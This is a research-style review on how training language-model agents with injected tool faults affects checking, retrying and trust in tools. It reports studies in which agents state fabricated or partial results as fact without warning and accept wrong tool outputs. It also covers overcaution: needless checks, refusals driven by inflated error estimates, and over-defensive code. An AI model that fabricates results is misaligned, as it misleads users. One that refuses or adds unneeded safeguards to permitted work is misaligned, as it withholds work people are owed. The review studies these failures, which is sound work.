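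In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) found that recent models already check before retrying, without special software. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, each asked to carry out every action exactly once. When a write succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes, because they first checked whether it had succeeded, while the two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. Li left the ninth model out of these averages because its runs were incomplete.

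Checking failed when the first request was still in progress. The agent found nothing and tried again, and then the original request went through as well. The strongest models duplicated 56% of these writes. In the threshold, d is close to zero for an immediate check, so further immediate checks would be excessive even though a mistake has serious consequences.

Waiting before the check raises d, but it also raises c. When requests could remain in progress for anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour before checking led to exactly one action in 84% of episodes and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per episode. When every service accepted idempotency keys, which protect against duplicates in advance, agents achieved exactly one action in 92% of episodes, in about one minute.

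A misleading check can be worse than no check. In Li's experiments, agents duplicated about 30% of the non-repeatable writes that they could look up, compared with 13% of the writes that they could not. The strongest models usually asked a human operator when they had no way to check, but when they could check, they trusted a lookup that did not yet show the original request.

### Actions that cannot be undone

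An agent facing an irreversible action can act, check first, or decline. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent with a 60-day-old shipping address. It should probably send routine documents there without asking, but confirm the address before shipping something valuable. If it cannot confirm, it should not ship the item.

They prove that as the loss from a mistake grows, the best choice moves from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. Checking may never be the best choice if it takes too much time or effort. Declining eventually becomes best because an imperfect check always leaves some doubt, and when the possible loss is large enough, even a reassuring result would not make the action worthwhile.

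The table shows this calculation for a check that adds a loss of 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, when declining adds a loss of 10. The numbers are losses from acting on a wrong premise.

| Believed probability of an error | Act without checking | Check first | Decline without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Below 453 | 453 to 15,920 | Above 15,920 |
| 5% | Below 53 | 53 to 1,520 | Above 1,520 |
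| 40% | Below 14 | 14 to 120 | Above 120 |

If the real probability is 0.5% but the agent behaves as if it were 40%, it checks many actions that it should simply carry out. Worse, when the penalty for a mistake is between 120 and 453, it refuses to act, even though acting without a check would be best. An evaluation that counts only extra checks would miss these unnecessary refusals.

Wang and colleagues also built a system that chooses checks based on what is at stake. In their main test, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. But acting without any check was harmful in 67% of cases in that test. The result shows that an agent can check more selectively when errors are common, but it provides little evidence about how much checking is right when they are rare.

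### Checks that cost almost nothing

If a check takes almost no time or effort, the threshold for using it is nearly zero, and even an agent that knows the exact fault rate should check almost everything. A high number of checks is therefore not by itself evidence of excess. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied quick automatic checks on commands an agent is about to run. These catch the agent's own errors and not the tool's, but the same reasoning applies. Checking a command's syntax and whether the named program exists caught half of all invalid commands and never flagged a valid one, so an agent loses almost nothing by running such a check every time.

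False alarms can make even a free check excessive. Althoubi's full set of checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10% of valid ones. If 5 commands in 1,000 are invalid, it raises about 104 alarms, of which 5 are real. Let f be the share of correct results that a check flags and F the cost of dealing with each false alarm. The condition becomes

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·F.

Suppose an uncaught error carries a penalty of 50, a false alarm carries a penalty of 5, and running the check carries none. The full check is then worthwhile only when more than about 1% of commands are invalid.

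Checks by language models can be expensive and raise many false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect false citations, found that a language model costs about a hundred times as much per citation as a rule-based tool. When false citations are rare, most of the model's alarms are wrong. *HALLMARK* therefore recommends language models mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the alarms.

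## Experiments that trained language-model agents on injected faults

In most experiments, agents trained on injected faults did about as well on working tools as comparable agents. Their success on working tools fell in two cases, where they seem to have learned the task poorly rather than become too cautious. But none of the studies counted how often an agent checked a result that was already correct, so they could have missed agents that verify too much.

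### Where clean success fell

Wu and colleagues changed only the fault rate between training runs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,198 successful trip-planning episodes, then used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 new requests. During reinforcement learning, each tool call failed with a fixed probability between 0 and 10%. They then tested the agents on 1,000 requests with no faults.

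Training at fault rates of up to 5% barely changed success on this test. At 10%, success and the other scores fell clearly. A model of the same size trained with the same reward but no faults succeeded on 48.2% of the test requests.

Wu and colleagues blame a shortage of reward. Their algorithm makes eight attempts at each request and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average, so it learns nothing when all eight score the same. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on 12.2% of test requests. If all requests were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail on 35% of them. A typical episode has about nine calls. If every fault also ruined its attempt, that share would rise to 53% at a fault rate of 5% and to 68% at 10%.

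That is a worst case, because an agent can retry and the reward gives some credit for partly correct plans. The calculation also doesn't explain a sudden drop between 5% and 10%. But it fits the training curves, which rose more slowly and less steadily at 10%.

Another experiment in the same study supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues trained a model only on hard requests, with no tool failures, and it succeeded on 25.9% of the test requests, compared with 49.9% for a model trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard requests. Making success rare in training can therefore greatly lower a model's success rate even if every tool works.

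Learned distrust is a less likely cause. Every injected fault was a visible message that the tool was unavailable, so the agent had no reason to doubt results that looked normal. The test prompt also included instructions to treat all tool output as authoritative and to use a single call for each piece of information. These instructions gave the agent little opportunity to show distrust, so the experiment is only weak evidence that fault training doesn't cause distrust.

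The wording of the error may have made the faults more harmful. An agent that believed the message would give up on its only flight-search tool, even though calling it again would have worked at least 90% of the time.

Chen, Cai and colleagues found that success on noise-free tasks fell when they added noise, a mix of tool faults and confusing users, to every training attempt. Their method, NoisyAgent, normally adds noise to at most half of the attempts. The table shows the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model on food-delivery tasks from VitaBench, a benchmark of consumer services, and on a noisy version of the same tasks.

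| Training | Test without noise | Test with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| No noise | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75% | 13.25% |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 22.25% | 21.50% |

The agent trained with noise in every attempt did barely better than the untrained model. On the noisy test, where extra caution should have helped, it also did worse than the agent trained without noise. Okamoto and colleagues saw the same pattern in a four-legged robot they trained with randomly weakened legs. In both cases, the likely explanation is that the agent never learned the task properly.

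The timing of the noise may have contributed. NoisyAgent sets the difficulty by comparing noisy attempts with clean ones, so it can't do this without clean attempts. But when some attempts stayed clean, using a fixed difficulty lowered the clean test score by less than one point, so the loss of clean attempts probably mattered more.

### Clean success when half of the attempts stayed clean

Training on noise did not reduce success on noise-free tasks when enough of the training attempts had no noise. Chen, Cai and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with GSPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it builds on. They tested models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on six sets of noise-free tasks, including retail, airline and travel services. NoisyAgent did better in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 3 percentage points.

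They suggest that noise makes training harder in a way that teaches more general skills, but the gains are too small to establish this. The delivery scores differ by multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which fits 100 tasks attempted four times each. The gain from 21.25% to 22.25% would then be four more successes in 400 attempts. The twelve comparisons also appear to come from only two pairs of trained models, so one lucky training run could have raised six of the scores.

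The appendix lists the test benchmarks' domains as sources of training tasks, so the scores may partly reflect practice on the same tasks. GSPO would have had the same advantage. The results are still good evidence that this kind of training doesn't greatly reduce success on tasks without injected faults.

*Bench2Robust* injected faults much more often, in half of the training attempts. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 937 retail tasks and tested it on 402 others. On test tasks without injected faults, its success rate averaged 64.5% over five test runs, compared with 64.3% before training. The runs varied so little that training is unlikely to have lowered its success rate on these tasks by much more than a percentage point.

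They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, whose clean success fell from 58.3% to 56.8%. Each figure comes from one set of test results, and a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

An unchanged score is less reassuring if training without faults would have improved it. In the delivery experiment, for example, ordinary reinforcement learning raised clean success from 13.75% to 21.25%, so an agent that stayed at 13.75% after fault training would have missed that gain. In *Bench2Robust*, there seems to have been little improvement to miss. On all 1,339 retail tasks, including the training tasks, a standard reinforcement-learning recipe reached 64.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 65.3%.

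Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also tested how the benefit of their full method depends on the fault rate. This method gives the trained agent a memory, which is a block of text about alternative tools and how often agents have recovered from each error. The last row of the table is an average of five test runs, and every other row comes from a single run.

| Random fault rate in the test | Untrained model | Trained model with memory | Difference in points |
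|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of calls | 21.6% | 43.8% | +22.2 |
| 20% | 35.3% | 56.0% | +20.7 |
| 10% | 49.0% | 61.4% | +12.4 |
| 5% | 53.2% | 62.2% | +9.0 |
| 0% | 64.3% | 63.9% | −0.4 |

The benefit shrinks as tools become more reliable, but it does not become a clear loss even when every call works. Linear interpolation between the last two rows gives a benefit of a little over 3 points at a fault rate of 2%, the lower of Datadog's two measurements. This estimate is rough because the tests could also block a tool for a whole episode, and some of the benefit at 5% may come from handling those outages.

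Most of the benefit probably comes from the memory. In tests at the 40% fault rate, memory alone raised the untrained model's success by 16.8 points, while training alone raised it by 6.3. The table is therefore better evidence about the combined system than about the effect of fault training alone on the policy.

### Calls, steps and tokens on working tools

Two of the studies report how many calls or steps agents used on tasks without faults, which shows wasted effort better than success rates do.

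| Study | Agent | Calls or steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Cai and colleagues | Untrained | 7.1 calls | 1,931 output, 7,091 reasoning |
| | Trained without noise | 7.4 calls | 1,982 output, 7,265 reasoning |
| | Trained with noise | 6.7 calls | 3,923 output, 7,534 reasoning |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | Untrained | 11.9 steps | 88,000 |
| | Untrained, with memory | 12.2 steps | 103,000 |
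| | Trained, with memory | 12.3 steps | 105,000 |

On retail tasks, the agent trained with noise made 9% fewer calls than the one trained without it. If it had learned to verify results that were fine, it should have made more calls, unless it saved even more elsewhere. It also made fewer calls when there was noise, 11.4 compared with 13.7.

The agent wrote about twice as much output, and its total text, including reasoning, grew by about 24%. Chen, Cai and colleagues think the longer replies are clearer and make some further calls unnecessary. The replies might also contain more warnings and requests for confirmation, a form of caution that a count of calls misses. Tool faults may not have caused the longer replies, because the agent also trained with vague and inconsistent users, and longer explanations could help it deal with them.

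In *Bench2Robust*, the trained agent with memory used 17,000 more tokens per task than the untrained model without memory, but memory alone accounts for 15,000 of them. When both agents had memory, training added only 2,000 tokens and 0.1 steps per task, or one extra step every ten tasks. An agent that checked every result would need close to twice as many steps.

The trained agent nevertheless handled silent faults better. In tests where tools returned plausible but wrong values, training raised the success rate of agents with memory from 29.2% to 39.8%. The trained agent apparently learned something useful about these faults without checking much more when its tools worked.

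These step counts come from one test run and don't include the trained agent without memory. That agent would be a better test of what the policy learned, because the memory itself contains instructions about caution, which could hide a difference between the trained and untrained policies. The instructions are to retry a failed tool at least once, to verify the data after switching tools, and to confirm every required field before an irreversible action.

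*PALADIN* is harder to interpret because its main test combines tasks with and without failures. In training, 80% of the episodes contained failures. The paper measures efficiency as one divided by the average number of steps, so its scores can be converted to steps. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the untrained agent averaged 2.1 steps, the *PALADIN* agent 3.2, and an agent trained only on successful episodes 4.5.

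The untrained Gemma agent completed only 24% of its tasks, compared with 78% for the *PALADIN* agent, so it may have used fewer steps because it gave up early. Agents trained on successful episodes are a better comparison, and the *PALADIN* agents took fewer steps than they did with all four models tested, although the *PALADIN* agents could also look up examples of how to recover from an error. Training mostly on failures did not make the *PALADIN* agents slower overall, but they may still have made extra checks on the clean tasks that don't show up in the averages.

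### More retrying after an error

Fault training seems to make agents more persistent after something goes wrong. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues describe a task in which a customer wanted to exchange a coffee machine and a laptop. When the untrained model's first lookup returned a garbled response, the model immediately passed the customer to a human, although it could have looked the customer up by email. In another attempt, the trained model got an error when it requested the order details, so it used a different tool and completed the exchange. The two attempts had different faults, so they illustrate the change in behavior but don't prove it.

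Agents can also become more persistent without seeing a failed tool call. Zhou and colleagues replaced all of the roughly 4,000 clean examples in an existing training recipe with examples whose text they had altered. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 128 of 199 clean tasks, and a public model trained on the clean examples solved 127. The margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points for each model, so a modest loss in performance could go undetected.

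Zhou and colleagues then made the first tool call fail in every test and scored what the model did next. They tried six kinds of error on each of 199 tasks, for a total of 1,194 trials.

| Outcome after the failed call | Trained on clean examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call, only text | 380 | 240 |

The model trained on altered examples gave up less often, and Zhou and colleagues infer that it had learned to retry more persistently. Before either kind of training, however, the original model made the correct call in about 37% of trials. Training on clean examples lowered this to 32%, and training on altered examples raised it to 41%. Roughly half of the 9-point gap between the two trained models therefore came from the harm done by clean training.

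Supervised training on clean examples, in which the model learns to imitate correct answers, was far more damaging. Afterward, the model made the correct call in only about 2% of trials. Clean training can itself make agents give up too easily, so an agent trained without faults is not a neutral standard for how much an agent should retry.

Whether the added persistence is excessive depends on the error. The test counted a repeated call as correct even after an authorization error, although a real agent would usually have to fix its credentials or stop. A model could therefore score well on this test and still waste calls on errors that retrying can't fix.

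*Bench2Robust* contains two warning signs of unwanted persistence or surrender, but neither is clear evidence that agents became too cautious with working tools. Without a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations and the repetition rate rose above 80%. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues do not report whether training without faults would also have collapsed. They also warn that training for persistence could encourage agents to retry real services too often.

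The other sign is that the agent handed more customers to a human as training went on. Handovers rose from 23.7% to 33.3% of attempts after the researchers introduced tasks with no working route to the goal. Handing over is the right response to those tasks, which made up a tenth and later a quarter of the scenarios. Clean success stayed the same, so the agent probably did not start abandoning many tasks it could have solved.

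### Why these experiments could miss excess caution

The agents in *Bench2Robust* could easily tell whether their tools were reliable. Visible errors were common in the faulty half of the training attempts, so a series of tool calls without an error was good evidence that the attempt had no injected faults.

Ignoring the limits on faults and the blocked tools, an ideal agent would give its first normal-looking result an 8% chance of being silently wrong. That chance falls as normal-looking results accumulate, even if the agent checks none of them. In a faulty attempt, 74% of responses look normal and another 14% of all calls return silent faults that look normal too, so 26% are visibly faulty. After k normal-looking results in a row, the probability that the latest one is silently wrong is

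(0.14/0.74) × 0.74ᵏ/(1 + 0.74ᵏ).

This is 3.4% for the fifth result and 0.9% for the tenth. Under the earlier assumptions, a check is worthwhile only above 2.5%, so the agent would stop checking from the seventh result onward. The argument about inflated priors therefore predicts only a little excess checking on working tools after this training, and the small increase in steps is compatible with that. A training mixture in which silent faults occurred without visible ones would be a harder test, because the agent could not treat a lack of visible faults as evidence against silent ones.

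The reward is another reason the results may not carry over to other training. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues penalized long episodes and repeated identical calls, which discourages excessive caution. Developers who reward only the final result could get more cautious agents from the same faults.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also trained each model only once. Their repeated tests measure how much one trained model's results vary, but not how much the results would vary if the model were trained again from the start. Two training runs with identical settings might produce agents with different checking habits, so a small difference between a fault-trained agent and a comparison agent could be due to chance in training.

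The largest model trained on faults in these studies has 32 billion parameters. Larger models might be better at recognizing when faults are likely, which would reduce unnecessary checks. They might also learn the training fault rate more accurately, which would make an inflated rate more harmful. These experiments give little basis for choosing between the two predictions.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

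Wu and colleagues varied only the fault rate, and Chen, Cai and colleagues counted tool calls on clean tasks. A decisive experiment would do both and count unnecessary checks separately from other calls. It would train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same algorithm, changing only how often tools return silent faults.

The reward should include a penalty for each check and a loss for each uncaught error, so that the right amount of checking can be calculated. If these are set to the values that gave the 2.5% threshold, and checks are independent of one another, each of four training fault rates would lead to a different prediction for an agent that has fully absorbed the rate it was trained on.

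| Silent faults in training | Predicted checks of each normal-looking result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0 |
| 5% | 1 |
| 20% | 2 |

The researchers would then test every agent on tools with a silent fault rate of 0.5%, which is too low to make any routine check worthwhile. If the agents still act as though faults were as common as in training, the last two groups should check far more than the first two. If all four groups check equally little, the agents have either adapted to the reliable tools or never learned the training rate. A jump in checking between the groups trained at 1% and 5% would be especially informative, because there is no reason to expect a general loss of skill from noisy training to begin at the fault rate where checking becomes worthwhile.

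Counting checks requires a definition that a program can apply. In a simulated shop, for example, a program can record each time the agent rereads a stock count, or looks it up with another tool, when nothing has changed since the last reading. It should count confirmations of payments and other actions separately, since these guard against larger losses. It should also record refusals and requests for the user's approval, because an agent could become more cautious without making any extra tool calls.

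The experiment would need some variations to find the cause of any extra checking:

- **Visible faults only.** Agents trained on timeouts and error messages should not check normal-looking results more often. If they do, they have learned a general distrust that the visible faults did not justify.
- **A fault rate that varies between episodes.** These agents should check a few results and then stop if all of them are right. Agents with a fixed habit of checking would continue.
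- **Clean attempts mixed in.** Comparing this version with one in which every episode has the same fault rate would measure how much protection the clean attempts give.

Researchers would also have to distinguish caution from poor learning, which they could do by testing every agent at every fault rate used in training. An agent that has learned to expect faults should do well at the rate it was trained at and waste effort at lower ones. An agent that has learned the task poorly should do worse than the others at most rates, including its own. The delivery experiment with noise in every attempt showed this second pattern. Researchers could also train some agents for longer, because an agent that has learned poorly should improve with more training.

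Each setting needs several training runs. Suppose the share of checked results has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs with identical settings. With one run per setting, the standard error of the difference between two settings would be 4.2 points, so a real difference of 5 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Five runs per setting would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

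A version that takes less work could use tests that researchers have already run. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested their trained model without memory on 402 clean tasks, five times, and did the same with the untrained model. If they kept the records, they could count how often each model read the same unchanged information twice. The counts would show whether an agent trained at a 40% fault rate checks working tools more than it did before training, but not which part of the training caused any difference.

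## Whether current agents trust their tools too much or too little

Current agents seem to trust their tools both too much and too little. They often pass on wrong results that look plausible, but they also repeat searches and write protective code unnecessarily. No published experiment appears to link this unnecessary work to fault rates in training.

The main objection to worrying about inflated fault rates is that agents start out trusting their tools too much, so training that makes tools seem less reliable than they are would bring that trust closer to the right level. This argument holds only if agents are too trusting at the fault rates of real tools, fault training lowers their trust, and lower trust changes what they finally report. The evidence on each point is mixed.

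### How often agents accept wrong results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models by altering what their tools returned to include either plausible or implausible errors. The agents answered factual questions with a web search, summarized documents with help from a second language model (a sub-agent), and solved arithmetic problems by running code. A plausible wrong search result might name a former German chancellor as the current one. Plausible wrong numbers were off by a factor of up to 2, and half of them also had the wrong sign. Implausible results answered an unrelated question or gave a number off by a factor of 2 to about 100.

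| Tool | Accepted a plausible wrong result | Accepted an implausible one | Accepted a plausible one on questions the model could answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 12.6% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | – | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

Stronger models did only somewhat better, if at all. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 accepted plausible wrong results 49% to 59% of the time.

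These rates don't by themselves show that agents trust tools too much. Yang and colleagues altered every relevant result in these tests, so an agent that was well calibrated for real code tools would have looked far too trusting. When a tool's result and an agent's own answer disagree, the agent should usually believe whichever is wrong less often. Without the tool, the 14 models got 85.3% of the arithmetic problems right on average. If a real code tool returned a wrong number once in 200 runs, independently of the model's mistakes, it would be right in about 97% of disagreements. If it were wrong 40% of the time, it would be right in only 18% of them. The break-even fault rate is about 15%.

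The calculation treats all problems as equally hard, but the agents varied their trust. They accepted plausible wrong numbers in 13% of additions and 57% of logarithms, which are much harder to check by hand. They accepted 56% of wrong numbers with the right sign and 15% of those with the wrong sign. A sensible agent would vary its trust in the same direction. But the sign of most of these results is easy to work out, so accepting a number with the wrong sign is a mistake at any realistic fault rate. So is accepting "11", one of the unrelated answers in the search test, as the name of the German chancellor.

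### Incomplete data and confident wrong answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested how four agents responded when a tool failed during a task involving files, databases and a small web server. In 2,100 runs with a fault, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of these runs ended in a fabrication, a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact. In the remaining runs, the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no result.

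The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did. When a tool returned incomplete data, agents fabricated in 38% of runs. When the operating system refused permission to read a file, they fabricated in 15% and failed honestly in 78%. In one run with incomplete data, an agent added up half of the rows and reported a total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent added those rows correctly, but the user still received a wrong total without a warning.

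When a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating the call would have returned the same bad data, so this figure alone doesn't show that the agents checked too little. They needed to use another way to get the answer, which the designers had built into every task.

A separate test changed only the content of the faulty response. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when the response contained misleading partial data, and in 16% when it contained a notice that the data was unavailable. Training on more timeouts and error messages is unlikely to solve the problem, since agents fabricate most often when no error appears.

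### Doubting, checking and acting on doubt

An agent can notice a problem with a tool's result and still accept it. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models reported a wrong number from the code tool. The smaller model had noted a conflict in 88% of these runs and mentioned the correct value in 73%. For the larger model, the figures were 96% and 64%.

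Checking more often didn't prevent the mistake either. Nearly every model made more calls when the code tool returned wrong numbers than when it returned correct ones, but running the code again produced the same distortion. Across the search and code tests, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained a wrong result. Excluding Muse-Glimmer-30B, the figure was 1.5%.

Doubting a tool's result, checking it and acting on the doubt are separate abilities. An agent can suspect an error without looking for independent evidence, or find the right value and still report the wrong one, so counting its tool calls measures only how much it checks.

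An agent can also collect evidence that it never uses. In a run that *CARE-PO* describes, Qwen3.5-9B made 20 calls on one question. Six of them returned a link to a useful table, but the agent never opened it and ran out of calls without answering.

The figures on noted conflicts cover only runs that ended with the wrong number, so they don't show how often doubt leads an agent to reject a bad result. Reasoning does seem to help. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents acted without writing out their reasoning first, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 46%. Reasoning mainly led agents to admit failure instead of giving false answers.

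The prompts may also explain part of the deference to the code tool. They told agents to use it, which a model could take as an instruction to report whatever it returned. Six models accepted wrong numbers from the tool in 40.2% of cases, but accepted the same numbers from the user in only 1.8%. The models had no tool to call in the user version, so the two tests differ in more than the source of the numbers. Still, the result suggests that the models could often have worked out the right answer but deferred to the tool.

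### Training on wrong results did not reliably reduce trust

If the objection is right, training on wrong results should make agents accept fewer of them. Yang and colleagues tried four ways of training three models on search questions. Supervised training had the models imitate 194 successful examples with correct search results. A second version added 64 recovery examples, in which a model had resisted a wrong result. Preference training used pairs of responses to the same wrong result and favored the one that resisted it. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and used each question twice, once with correct search results and once with altered ones.

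The table gives two changes in percentage points, first in accuracy when the results are correct and then in how often the model accepted a plausible wrong result. A good method would leave the first near zero and make the second clearly negative.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
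| Supervised, with recovery examples | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| Preference training | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Training with recovery examples lowered all three models' accuracy when tool results were correct, though the drop for Qwen3-30B could be chance. Excess distrust probably didn't cause these drops, even though it would have the same effect, because GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B lost even more accuracy when they trained only on examples with correct results. A Qwen model wrote all the examples, so the other two models may have lost accuracy by imitating a different model's style.

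Only preference training reduced acceptance of wrong results in every model, and by at most 5 points. No method reliably taught the models to resist wrong results while keeping their accuracy with correct ones.

The reinforcement-learning result is the most relevant to inflated fault rates. Half of the training examples contained altered search results, far more than a real search tool is likely to return. Training barely changed the model's trust in search results or its accuracy when they were correct. This is evidence against both the objection and the worry about excess caution, but the training lasted only 226 steps. It also offered little to learn from on questions the model couldn't answer from memory, because if every search result was wrong, all of its attempts would usually fail.

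Yang and colleagues also varied the fault rate directly. They trained Gemma-4-12B to match a teacher model's answers to questions that came with search results, and corrupted 10%, 25% or 80% of those results.

| Corrupted results in training | Accuracy with correct results | Accepted a plausible wrong result | Test questions on which the model received a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 93.1% | 79.1% | 359 of 418 |
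| 10% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 175 of 418 |
| 25% | 73.0% | 82.2% | 180 of 418 |
| 80% | 58.6% | 81.3% | 91 of 418 |

The trained models were as likely as before to accept a wrong result, but they received far fewer of them, perhaps because they searched less. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The original model answers 45.5% of the questions correctly without searching. Suppose the trained models searched less in proportion to the last column and answered the other questions from memory. Their accuracy when search results are correct would then be about 69%, 69% and 58%, close to what Yang and colleagues measured.

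Avoiding a tool is also a form of caution, but acceptance rates don't measure it. Every training example began after the search, though, so the models may simply have lost the habit of searching. The experiment had no version trained only on correct results, and the 80% version used 1,200 examples while the others used about 600 and 700. These results therefore don't show that the fault rate caused the drop in accuracy.

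Fault training can improve how agents handle wrong results, as it did with the silent faults in *Bench2Robust*. That agent may have learned more because it could make further calls after a suspicious result and practiced doing so.

### Signs of too much checking

Other studies found that current agents often do unnecessary work. For *CARE-PO*, a language model reviewed 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and other tools. It found that the agent could have dropped a call or merged it with another in 83% of runs, and that 68% of all calls were removable in this way. Of the runs with removable calls, 91% contained calls that added no new information, such as those confirming a fact again, and 63% contained near-identical repeats.

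*CARE-PO* attributes the wasted tool calls mainly to training that rewards a correct final answer and does not penalize calls. The indirect evidence is that the two models wasted calls at similar rates despite their different sizes. The study did not examine fault rates in training.

Some repeated calls look more like forgetting than distrust. *MEMTRACK* (2025), which tests agents on long tasks across several workplace platforms, found that about 20% of calls were redundant. One GPT-5 agent opened the same ticket on its 8th and 25th calls. Agents tended to look up information again after a gap of three or more turns, which is consistent with having lost track of it.

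The way an agent plans also affects how often it repeats a call. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 30% to 45% of tasks when it planned one step at a time, but in only 2% to 6% when it planned the whole task in advance. The model was the same, so its training can't explain the difference. But the repeats often followed a failed or empty result, and training on faults that clear after a retry could encourage them. Of the behaviors in this section, this one has the most plausible connection to fault training, though it is untested.

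Some agents repeat completed work because of their instructions, as the baseline agents of Mansoor and colleagues did.

Prompts can also affect how many tests coding agents write. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on 500 real software problems, using a prompt that recommended testing unusual cases. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the problems and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Changing the prompt to encourage or discourage test files changed the number of problems solved by at most 13 out of 500 for each of four models, and no change was statistically significant. Many of the test files therefore seem unnecessary for solving these problems, although they could still help a person review the code. The study does not establish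 why the models' habits differ so much.

Calling a tool too readily can be a sign of too much trust. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found that six small models often called tools when they should have asked the user for missing information. One tried to play a song on Spotify without knowing its title. The researchers measured each model's internal signals for and against calling a tool, and found that the models favored calling when the signals were balanced. Counteracting this bias made five of the six models better at recognizing when not to call. The experiments don't show which part of training produced the bias.

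### Code that guards against unlikely errors

The best-known complaint about overcautious models is about the code they write. Andrej Karpathy (2025), an early member of OpenAI, wrote in October that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", even extremely unlikely ones. An exception is an error that stops a program unless the code handles it. In an interview with Patel that month, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called coding models "way too over-defensive" and complained that they kept adding error-handling code he didn't need.

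Karpathy suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause but wrote that he did not know what the labs were doing. Injected tool faults are one possibility. A simpler one is a reward that counts any crash as a failure, which would teach a model to prevent crashes even if its tools always worked.

This kind of caution can make a program less reliable. One user, replying to Karpathy, described models that insert made-up values so that a function can never fail. Such code turns explicit faults into silent ones, which agents handle worst.

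Newer work suggests the problem persists. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tested eight models in two agent programs and found that unnecessary defensive work was common and did not correlate with how well a model completed its tasks. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) compares explicit instructions with open ones. For example, one version tells the agent to just run a particular test file and report the result, while the other only asks whether the tests pass. As its title indicates, the study traces over-defense to choices the instructions leave open. This helps explain when agents become defensive, but not why they choose caution in those cases.

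Agents that write extra defensive code may still miss the problems that matter. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), 11 models solved an average of 60.7% of programming tasks but handled only 14.8% of the defects that the task description left out. The benchmark doesn't penalize unnecessary defensive code, so it can't show whether these models write too much.

An agent that sees many simulated failures in training might also mistake a strange but genuine tool result for part of a test. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens or whether it varies with the fault rate in training.

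### What a calibrated agent would do

Researchers could test for both mistakes by giving an agent the same tasks with two sets of tools that look identical. Suppose one set returns silent faults on 0.5% of calls and the other on 10%. As in the earlier example, a check carries a penalty of 1 and catches 80% of errors, and reporting a wrong result carries a penalty of 50. Routine checks are worthwhile only with the less reliable tools. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 results from each set, assuming a calibrated agent has already learned which set it is using.

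| Agent | Reliable tools: wrong results reported | Reliable tools: total cost | Unreliable tools: wrong results reported | Unreliable tools: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: checks only the unreliable tools | 5 | 250 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Never checks | 5 | 250 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Checks everything | 1 | 1,050 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Checks everything but ignores half of the errors it finds | 3 | 1,150 | 60 | 4,000 |

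In practice, a calibrated agent would first have to check a few results to learn which set of tools it had. With either set, it would investigate a result that conflicted with strong evidence, such as a sum with the wrong sign. If it confirmed an error, it would use a better source or tell the user that it had none.

The objection holds only if fault training moves agents from the second row toward the first. If it makes them more suspicious in general, they would move to the third row, where they waste effort on reliable tools. Agents that don't act on what they find would end up in the last row, where they run every check but still report most of the wrong results.

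## Preventing excess caution during training

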